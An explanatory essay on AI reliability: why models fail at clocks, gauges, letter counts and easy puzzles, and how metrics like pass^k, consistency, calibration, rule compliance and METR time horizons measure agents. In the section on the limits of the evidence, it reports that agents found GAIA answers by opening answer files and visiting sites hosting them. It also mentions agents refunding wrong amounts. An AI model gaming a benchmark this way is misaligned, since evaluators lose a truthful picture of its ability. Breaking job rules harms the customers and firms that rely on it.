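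Few people need a chatbot to read a clock, but engineers and drivers read gauges regularly. In an example from the same 2025 study, GPT-5 read an ammeter showing 20 amperes as 26. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* suggests a reason why models might fail at both. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but accuracy drops sharply when the pointer stops short, as an hour hand usually does, because the model has to extend the line outwards. A gauge needle that stops short of its scale poses the same problem. The case for a shared cause is stronger here than for the car wash and AA-Briefcase because the operation is nearly identical, but it is still a prediction that the clock result extends to gauges.

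Freelance 3D work has less in common with clock reading, but models make mistakes there too. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone. The Center for AI Safety judged Claude Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection found the small claws that hold the stone unprofessional. A customer who looked only at the picture might not notice the fault until a jeweller tried to make the ring.

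A model that submits a faulty 3D object, such as the ring, may be unable to see the fault, as with the clock hands. It may also never have looked at the object, or it may have seen the fault but been unable to use the software well enough to fix it. AA-Briefcase results suggest that looking matters. Claude Fable 5 inspected images of its own work 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only about once in ten tasks and often submitted files it had never viewed. The models that looked most also scored highest for presentation.

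The Remote Labor Index contains more direct evidence that failures are not confined to pointless tasks. Clients paid for music transcription and for playtesting a real-time game. The Center for AI Safety reports that a skilled person can do this work quickly but current models still can't.

### Unlikely answers and unusual wording

Language models first learn to predict text, which may explain some of their errors. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training would make a model lean towards probable text even when a task has one correct answer and probability is irrelevant. "Autoregression" means producing text one piece at a time, each predicted from what came before.

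One experiment used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message should make no difference. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

The weakness has shrunk but not disappeared. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better overall, particularly on rare versions of familiar tasks, but its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used fewer reasoning steps when the answer was likely. These models are old, so the figures don't show how current models perform.

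Deciphering a coded message is usually pointless, but the mechanism behind failures on that task could also cause errors in useful work that requires copying unlikely strings exactly. A model that favours probable text might replace part numbers, rare surnames or the odd spellings in old contracts with something more familiar. The cipher experiments do not measure how often this happens in useful work.

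The link to customers who phrase the same request in different ways is fairly weak. One customer may ask to exchange a jacket for a larger size, and another may write that the thing from Tuesday doesn't fit, but the correct action is the same. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the output mattered more than that of the input, so their account predicts only a modest effect from an unusual request. If a customer-service model handles the two messages differently, it may simply have misunderstood the second one.

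Text that surrounds a request can have a much larger effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) studied an instruction that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason in a fixed structure before answering the car-wash question. On its own, the instruction produced the right answer in all 100 trials, so a company that tested it only that way would have thought the problem solved. Inside the long set of instructions used by a working product, it produced the right answer in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

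### Counting letters, before and after the patch

In 2024 people noticed that leading models often counted two r's in "strawberry", which has three. The usual explanation is that software splits text into pieces called tokens before the model receives it. A token may be a whole word or a part such as "berry", and the model receives a number for each token instead of its letters. To count letters, the model must have learned how each token is spelled and then add up the counts for all the tokens.

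Tokenisation probably doesn't fully explain why models miscount letters. In *Why Do Large Language Models Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Fu, Ferrando and colleagues found that most models could recognise which letters a word contained but could not count them. Word frequency had little effect on errors. Errors rose most with the number of letters that appeared more than once, which suggests that counting itself was a problem.

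Developers found several ways around the failure. A model that reasons before answering can spell the word out one letter at a time, which turns the letters into separate tokens, and then number them. Anthropic told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to number each letter before answering, in standing instructions it published in 2025. A model with a programming tool can write a line of code that counts the letters exactly.

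The failure returned in August 2025. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, users posted conversations in which ChatGPT insisted that "blueberry" has three b's. The earlier fix had depended on slow reasoning, but ChatGPT was by then sending questions that looked easy, as spelling questions do, to a faster model that reasoned less. This is a likely reason for the error, though OpenAI has not confirmed it for those conversations.

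This history partly fits the view that failures can be confined to pointless tasks, since a well-known failure can become rare within a year. But the fix added a procedure without changing what the model receives, so it worked only when the procedure ran. A clerk who uses the model to check whether an address fits on a form faces the same risk as the person asking about blueberries.

### How training can produce a strange failure

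Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so they struggle to trace the origin of its failures. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model himself. He trained it only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote each scrambled board as 16 tokens, followed by the moves that solved it, and trained the model to predict the next token in a million of these sequences.

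The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new puzzle boards, 2,996 of them with the same moves as the teaching program. It could not have memorised the solutions, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to stop. In both cases it assigned its first mistake a probability of over 97%.

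The model did worse on the boards that people find easiest because its training data included almost none of them. Bhatia's million training boards were random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the set probably contained none.

The model's errors depend on what was common in its training, not on whether the task is useful. It would fail at paid work if a toy company hired it to complete nearly finished puzzles, but would look excellent if the company wanted scrambled ones solved. Results from a small model trained on only one puzzle cannot prove that the car-wash failure arose in the same way, and a language model trained on much of the internet has far more to generalise from. But they do show that a model can solve hard cases almost perfectly and still fail confidently on easy ones.

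### Weak steps inside useful tasks

A more general argument, which we can call the embedding argument, holds that no weakness is safe to ignore because any operation can be a step in some useful task. Which operations are useful depends on what people want, while the model's errors depend on how developers built and trained it. If an energy company starts accepting photographs of old dial meters, reading dials becomes useful to its customers, but the models they use don't get any better at it.

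Training on what customers want makes models fail somewhat less often on the tasks they ask for. But the improvement lags behind demand, so the remaining failures should be concentrated in tasks that are not yet worth a developer's attention. Some of those tasks are pointless, but others are useful to a small firm, became useful only recently, or produce results that nobody can grade automatically.

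A weakness in only a few steps can also make a model fail a large share of tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and the model never fails at 198 of them but fails 30% of the time at each of the other two. If any mistake ruins the result and the two failures are independent, the model completes the task with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. The model would still score 99.7% on a test of individual steps. If a tool cuts the failure rate at the two weak steps to 3%, the probability of completing the task rises to $0.97 \times 0.97 \approx 0.94$.

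| Failure rate at each weak step | Success if the other 198 steps never fail | Success if each of the other 198 fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 40% |
| 3% | 94% | 77% |
| 0% | 100% | 82% |

If the two weak steps involve the same misunderstanding, they will tend to fail together, and success could be as high as 70%. Many mistakes are also recoverable. If the model detected every failure at the weak steps and retried once, with a 30% chance of failing again, success would rise to about 83%. If it detected only half of them, success would be about 65%. Bhatia's model assigned high confidence to its wrong moves, so it would have detected none of these failures.

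The embedding argument shows that a weakness can matter, but not that it often does. If one useful task in a hundred contains the two weak steps, the model's average success on useful tasks falls only from 100% to 99.5%. If three in ten contain them, it falls to about 85%. Letter counting is probably near the first case. Working out an unstated requirement must be much closer to the second, since almost any request from a colleague leaves something out. The more reasonable version of the original claim may therefore hold for letter counting but not for the car wash question, even though both became famous as silly questions.

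### Tools, training and careful users

There are three good arguments that failures can still be kept out of useful work. One is that models can use tools. A calculator, a character-counting program or a database search can replace a weak operation with a nearly perfect one, and the drop from 30% to 3% in the example shows how much this can help.

But the model has to recognise when it needs the tool. R&D World describes a clip in which a TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and got a confident answer of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a known issue and said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Timing a run is useful, and a stopwatch is a simple tool. Some weaknesses have no obvious tool to fix them. A model can use a program to count letters, but not to find out that a car has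 to come along unless it already suspects that something is missing.

Developers can also train models on the tasks they fail. Adding a few thousand nearly solved boards to Bhatia's data would probably fix his model, and the rise in ClockBench scores, whatever its cause, shows that clock reading is not a fixed limit. But a fix may teach something cruder than the missing ability. Li and colleagues instructed models to list, before answering, the conditions that must hold. On a broader set of 500 questions, this raised the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On their matched pairs it did not help, and the model became slightly more likely to act on requirements that were absent. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction in their main analysis produced a reliable gain, and it was small. Wu and colleagues report that prompting alone greatly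 reduced the failures in their tests. But every request contained a trap, so a model that had merely become more likely to assume one would also have scored better.

The third reply is that people learn what a model is bad at and give it something else to do. This probably accounts for much of the value firms already get from these models. An accountant who knows that her model misreads scanned receipts will type in the figures herself. In the 200-step task, someone who knows which two steps the model is bad at can do them by hand and leave the other 198 to the model.

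All these replies depend on knowing where the model is weak. On a new kind of task, nobody has yet found the weak steps, so nobody has built the tool, collected the training examples or learned when to step in. A user who doesn't know which two of the 200 steps to check has to check them all, which may take as long as doing the work herself. Checking the hard parts first, as she would with a human assistant, won't help much either, because Bhatia's model failed on the boards she would have trusted it with.

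Failures on pointless tasks are useful because they can warn of failures on practical ones. Nobody needs a model's answer to the car-wash question, but that answer was an early sign that the model might also miss the reason to drive to the tyre shop. An odd failure deserves more attention the more closely the operation behind it resembles something in the user's own work. A model that misreads clocks may still be suitable for translating contracts, but its skill at translation is no reason to trust it to read gauges.

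### Useful without being general

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, accepts that language models are useful and may become far more so, perhaps enough to transform the economy. But he denies that they are on the way to general intelligence. He thinks people use a correct method of general reasoning, and that a system can approximate this method without having it. He compares this to approximating a mathematical function with a polynomial.

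Such an approximation can be excellent in one range and useless outside it. For example, the sine of $x$ is very close to $x - x^3/6$ near zero. At $x = 0.5$ the true value is 0.4794 and the approximation gives 0.4792, but at $x = 3$ the true value is 0.14 and the approximation gives −1.5. Someone who only needed small values of $x$ would have no reason to want the real function. Adding more terms extends the range where the approximation is good, much as more training extends the range of tasks a model can do, but every such polynomial goes wrong if $x$ is large enough.

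On Ruthenis's view, an approximation of general ability could differ from the real thing by being more uneven, needing much more computing power, and being unable to extend itself to new fields without help. It could still complete most of the work that people pay for now. The difference would appear when the work changed, and would matter most to anyone hoping the system would make discoveries on its own.

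Critics of this view doubt that there is one correct method to approximate. There may be many ways of thinking, each good at different things, in which case uneven ability is normal, and people have it too. Another objection is that some approximations improve themselves. A person's judgments are noisy, but on an engineering question she can keep checking and correcting until the answer is as accurate as she needs. A model that could do the same on unfamiliar tasks would be hard to distinguish from a general reasoner, however it worked inside. To do so, it would first have to be uncertain about its wrong answers, but the tile model assigned a probability of over 97% to its wrong first move.

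## How is reliability measured?

In the 200-step example, a person who knew which two steps the model was bad at could do them by hand, but this works only if the model is bad at the same steps next time. She cannot learn whether it will be from a success rate, which averages over different tasks and over repeated attempts at the same task.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents, which are models that take a series of actions using software tools, attempt the same set of tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the others, while agent B has an independent 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score about 80% on a single run through the set. But if each attempts every task eight times, A succeeds all eight times on 80% of the tasks, and B on only about 17%, since $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$.

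Suppose models A and B each fail at about one in five tasks in a set. A fails at the same tasks every time, so a user who gives it each task once learns which to hand over and which to keep. B fails at different tasks from week to week, so she can't learn this by trying each task once.

Once A has solved a task, it will solve it again, whereas B still has an 80% chance on the next attempt. On a new task, A's record helps only if the user can tell which kinds of task it fails. If A fails whenever a task involves a scanned document, for example, she can predict the next failure. If she can find no pattern, she should give both agents an 80% chance on a new task of the same sort. A's advantage then starts with the second attempt, because the first shows whether A can solve the task.

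B is the better agent when results are easy to check. A team with good automated tests can let B retry a programming task until an attempt passes, and B will eventually solve them all, while A will never solve more than 80%. But an airline whose agent pays out refunds would prefer A. A time horizon at 80% success is also an average, so it does not distinguish A from B either.

### pass@k and pass^k

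Two measures capture this difference. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an agent solves task $t$ with probability $p_t$, then over $T$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

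| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

Pass^8 is the probability that an agent succeeds on all eight independent attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. An agent that averages 80% on single attempts can have a pass^8 anywhere from 17%, if it has an 80% chance of success on every task, to 80%, if it always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Raising a benchmark score to the eighth power therefore gives only the lowest possible value.

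*ReliabilityBench* (2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests at an airline and a shop. When Sierra, the company that built τ-bench, first tested 12 models on it, the best agent, which used GPT-4o, solved fewer than half the tasks on average.

To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. The estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one:

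$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ runs of a task. The evaluator estimates it for each task, then averages over tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in four of five runs. The five runs make ten pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, an estimate that is too high on average. Counting groups of successful runs requires at least $k$ runs per task, so five runs cannot give pass^8 without an assumption about how the agent's failures are spread.

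*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the simplest measure, the share of tasks that an agent solves in every run. To compare two versions of an agent on the same tasks, it uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that moved into or out of the "always solved" group. If eight tasks moved in and two moved out, the improvement could be luck, because ten flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

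### Twelve metrics and 15 models

pass^k covers only repetition under identical conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found four concerns that recur across these fields. They call them consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure them with twelve metrics that each run from 0 to 1.

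Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps, and an answer must match the reference answer. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

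Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, to zero for models that allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task $t$, that task scores $(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$, and outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. With enough runs, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$. When computed from the true probabilities, outcome consistency equals $1 - 4(\text{pass\textasciicircum}1 - \text{pass\textasciicircum}2)$, which for B is $1 - 4(0.80 -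 0.64) = 0.36$.

An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score. The score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with average success $a$ cannot score below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0 at 50%, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. Using only five runs also overstates consistency, since a few runs often agree by luck. B would average about 0.49 over five runs.

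Two further metrics compare the actions an agent takes. One checks whether it uses the same types of action in the same proportions from run to run, and the other whether it takes them in the same order:

$$C^{d}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \text{average JSD}, \qquad C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \text{average } \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer run}}$$

Both averages are over pairs of runs. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two runs use actions in identical proportions and 1 when they share no actions. The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of actions into the other. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests in one run, but edits, reads and tests in another. The proportions match, so the first metric is 1. Two of the three positions differ, so the second is $1 - 2/3 = 0.33$. Neither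 metric shows whether the difference matters. An auditor may want the same steps every time, but a different order may be equally good, and an agent can follow the same bad plan in every run.

Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls to other software vary:

$$C_{\text{res}} = e^{-\overline{\text{CV}}}$$

Here $\overline{\text{CV}}$ is the average coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a job costs $2 on average with a standard deviation of $1, and the other resources have the same coefficient of variation, the score is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. An agent that uses the same amount of each resource every time scores 1, even if it uses far more than it needs.

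In the experiment, agents took similar types of action from run to run but in different orders, and their resource use varied a lot on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

The dependence of consistency scores on accuracy may explain part of the larger models' variability. A weak model can look consistent because it consistently fails. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The four agents above it are the four most accurate, at 74.6% to 80.0%. The ten agents with accuracy in between all have a consistency of 0.73 or less, and the lowest, 0.55, belongs to an agent that is right 50.3% of the time. Comparing models of similar accuracy would show how much of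 the larger models' variability remains.

### Robustness

Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{accuracy under normal conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio for three kinds of change. The first is faults, such as a request that times out. The second is a change to the environment that presents the same information in a different format. For example, a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM. The third is paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user.

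One measure of reliability is an agent's success rate on reworded tasks divided by its success rate on the original tasks. An agent that solves 60% of tasks as written and 45% after rewording scores 0.75. But an agent that solves 10% either way scores 1, and so does one that solves 60% before rewording and a different 60% after it. The ratio also covers only the changes that the evaluators chose to test.

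Most agents handled faults well, with 12 of the 15 scoring 0.95 or more, but the test may have been easy. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, 20% of calls fail at first, and the test software then retries each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only when all three retries fail. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, agents saw errors in about 2% of calls ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$).

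The agents differed more in how well they handled paraphrase, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. This may be because a small difference in how an agent reads a GAIA question can lead it to search for something different, whereas the airline booking system in τ-bench allows only a few valid actions. If so, an agent that handles rewording well in a narrow job may handle it badly in an open-ended one.

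A paraphrase can also change the task. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the blog on which the researchers announced their work, pointed out that one published example changed three checked bags to three bags in total. An agent given that paraphrase could book the wrong number of bags by following its instructions. The example comes from a set of stronger rewordings than those used for the main results, so it doesn't show that those results are wrong. But the only automatic checks Rabanser and colleagues describe remove formatting debris and very short outputs, so similar errors could have gone undetected.

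### Predictability

An agent that fails one time in five is much easier to use if it can identify its failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, and they scored these ratings in three ways.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. The evaluator sorts $N$ results into $B$ groups by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ in each group with the share of successes $\bar{y}_b$:

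$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of results in group $b$. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score covers both:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in result $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

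Suppose three agents each solve seven tasks out of ten.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 90% on every task | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 95% on the seven successes, 30% on the three failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding mistakes, because it gives the same rating to good and bad work. The third has worse calibration, but its user could accept everything rated 95% and check the rest. Calibration does not measure this ability to separate good work from bad. Discrimination does, but it does not measure whether the ratings match actual success rates. An agent that rated its successes 99% and its failures 98% would have perfect discrimination, but its user would probably trust both.

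The Brier score has a different weakness because it rises with accuracy. An agent that always states its true success rate $a$ scores $1 - a(1-a)$, so it gets 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%, without ever identifying a failure. All three metrics also rely on ratings given after the work is done, but a user deciding whether to hand over a task would want them beforehand.

Calibration improved markedly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on τ-bench the simulated customer's reactions help the agent tell whether it has succeeded. An agent answering a GAIA question from the web gets no similar feedback.

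The improvement on τ-bench started from a low base, where accepting only the most confident answers raised accuracy no more than accepting answers at random for most models. Some agents do better on GAIA despite the lack of progress. The top-ranked agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA has a calibration of 0.97 and a discrimination of 0.80.

Discrimination matters more than calibration for someone who relies on past success. A model with good calibration but poor discrimination can give 80% confidence on every task of a kind it gets right 80% of the time. The user may already know that rate from the model's record, and still has to check every result to find the wrong ones. The small model that solved tile puzzles had an extreme form of this problem, with over 97% confidence in the move it got wrong.

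### Safety

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how much harm their failures do. For example, one might occasionally put a file in the wrong folder, while the other occasionally deletes a shared drive. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" to mean only how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how bad the consequences could be. They do not test agents against deliberate attacks or test whether a model's goals match its user's.

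Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as the rule that it must verify a customer's identity. Harm severity is based only on the tasks with a violation. Each of these tasks gets a weight $w$ for its worst violation, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high:

$$S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - \text{average } w, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

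An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks gets a safety score of $1 - 0.08 \times 0.25 = 0.98$, where 0.25 is the severity of the violation. An agent that does something disastrous in 2% of tasks gets the same score, $1 - 0.02 \times 1 = 0.98$. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results on other measures cannot obscure rare disasters. The safety score still obscures them, so a buyer needs to see the violation rate and severity separately, and preferably the violations themselves.

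Recent models broke the rules less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged the violations from records of the agents' work. Its instructions defined a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" severity and listed privacy breaches as an example, but the final metric counts that range as medium, with half the weight of high severity.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran the same comparisons three times with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, and all three runs picked the same winner in only 76.3% of cases. That judge was comparing work, so the figure does not apply directly to judges that look for violations. But it suggests that evaluators should repeat the judging as well as the tasks.

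### Small gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues compare agents' overall reliability by averaging their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but this average rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

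The detailed scores for two OpenAI models on τ-bench show where the gains came from. They are from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last row is the score a model would get by always stating its average success rate $a$, which is $1-a(1-a)$.

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
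| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Brier score from stating the average | 0.761 | 0.837 |

Comparing raw increases in accuracy and reliability can mislead because they have different scales, and a score that starts near 0.8 has little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much of each score's shortfall from 1 disappeared. With GPT-5.5, the failure rate fell by nearly half, from 39.7% to 20.5%, but the shortfall in outcome consistency fell by only about a sixth, from 0.205 to 0.171. Consistency did lag behind accuracy, though with only 26 tasks a difference this small could be chance.

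Predictability improved much more. But GPT-5.5 would have got almost exactly the same Brier score by rating every task 79.5%, so its ratings were hardly more informative overall than its average. GPT-5.2's ratings were worse than that.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is always right, and the lower limit on consistency shows that it is nearly true near perfect accuracy, since an agent with 99% accuracy must have a consistency score of at least 0.96. But at 80% accuracy, agents A and B are both possible, and most of the agents in the experiment were below 80%.

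They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, since someone using a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate an unreliable assistant, but nobody catches the mistakes of an agent that issues refunds unsupervised. The success rate needed to make delegation worthwhile therefore depends partly on who checks the work.

### Limits of the evidence

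Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and only one scaffold for each. Another scaffold might change the results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC games. They also warn that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The 15 models they tested go up to May 2026, so the results do not cover Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

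Four outside readers independently reported a mistake in the first draft's formula for outcome consistency, which has since been corrected. The formula gave a score of 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* had announced that draft, which covered 14 models, and concluded that reliability had improved only modestly. That conclusion still holds with the new formula and newer models, but consistency scores from the draft are not comparable with the current ones.

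The team also found that agents could find the answers to GAIA. The correct answer was in a file that agents could open, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers closed all three routes before producing the final results. An agent that looks up the answers will be very consistent, but its consistency is no evidence that it could answer other questions.

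No other team appears to have repeated the whole experiment, though others have adopted some of its measures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends several of them for testing financial agents, including consistency across equivalent inputs, robustness, compliance with rules and calibration (the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence). It has evaluators score each measure separately against a minimum they set before the test, so an agent cannot make up for poor consistency with good calibration.

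In reliability engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence. They would also count it as reliable behaviour when an agent notices that it lacks the information to answer and passes the task to a person. Under the Princeton scores, that agent would usually fail the task but get some credit for predictability if it rated its confidence low.

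Rabanser and colleagues agree that their metrics fall short of the engineering definition. But they argue that nobody can yet list the conditions an agent will meet, since it may encounter any website, tool or instruction, and that measuring behaviour now will help researchers work out a stricter definition. This is reasonable for comparing models, but someone who wants to rely on a model can't tell from a consistency score of 0.83 on 26 airline tasks which other tasks the score applies to.

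Pan and colleagues add that evidence of reliability goes out of date when a firm changes the model, the prompt or a tool, so the firm has to retest whatever the change might affect. A firm that has learned the boundary of an agent like A may therefore have to find it again after an upgrade, even if the new model has a higher average.

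## Where does the capability boundary lie relative to practical value?

To decide which tasks to give a model, a firm needs to locate the model's capability boundary, the line between tasks the model completes at a given success rate and tasks it does not. Drawing that line requires choosing a scale that orders tasks by how likely the model is to complete them. It also requires choosing the success rate, since a model can complete a task more often than not and still fail too often to be worth using.

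The best-known way to locate a model's capability boundary is to order tasks by how long they take a person. Researchers have also ordered tasks by difficulty and by the mental abilities they require. The success rate a model needs to be useful depends on how much effort it takes to check its work and how much harm the missed errors do.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time,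 it mostly uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put such tasks at 29% of the 228 in the suite METR introduced in January 2026.

The model attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \gamma \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the length of the task. METR chooses $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to fit the curve to the model's results. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 4 at 80%. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds by the same factor. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

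METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to the results for its original task suite in December 2025, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the model's curve of success against task length, on which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.5.

The boundary is therefore nearly eleven times closer for someone who needs 80% success than for someone who accepts 50%. The gap was smaller for the earlier models in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

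A horizon of nearly five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each project, and someone who already knew it would probably have finished sooner, so the horizon does not mean that the model can do what an experienced employee does in five hours.

### Does a model fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, which assumes that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life, which equals the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

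On this model, the horizon at any success rate $p$ follows from the 50% horizon:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data are.

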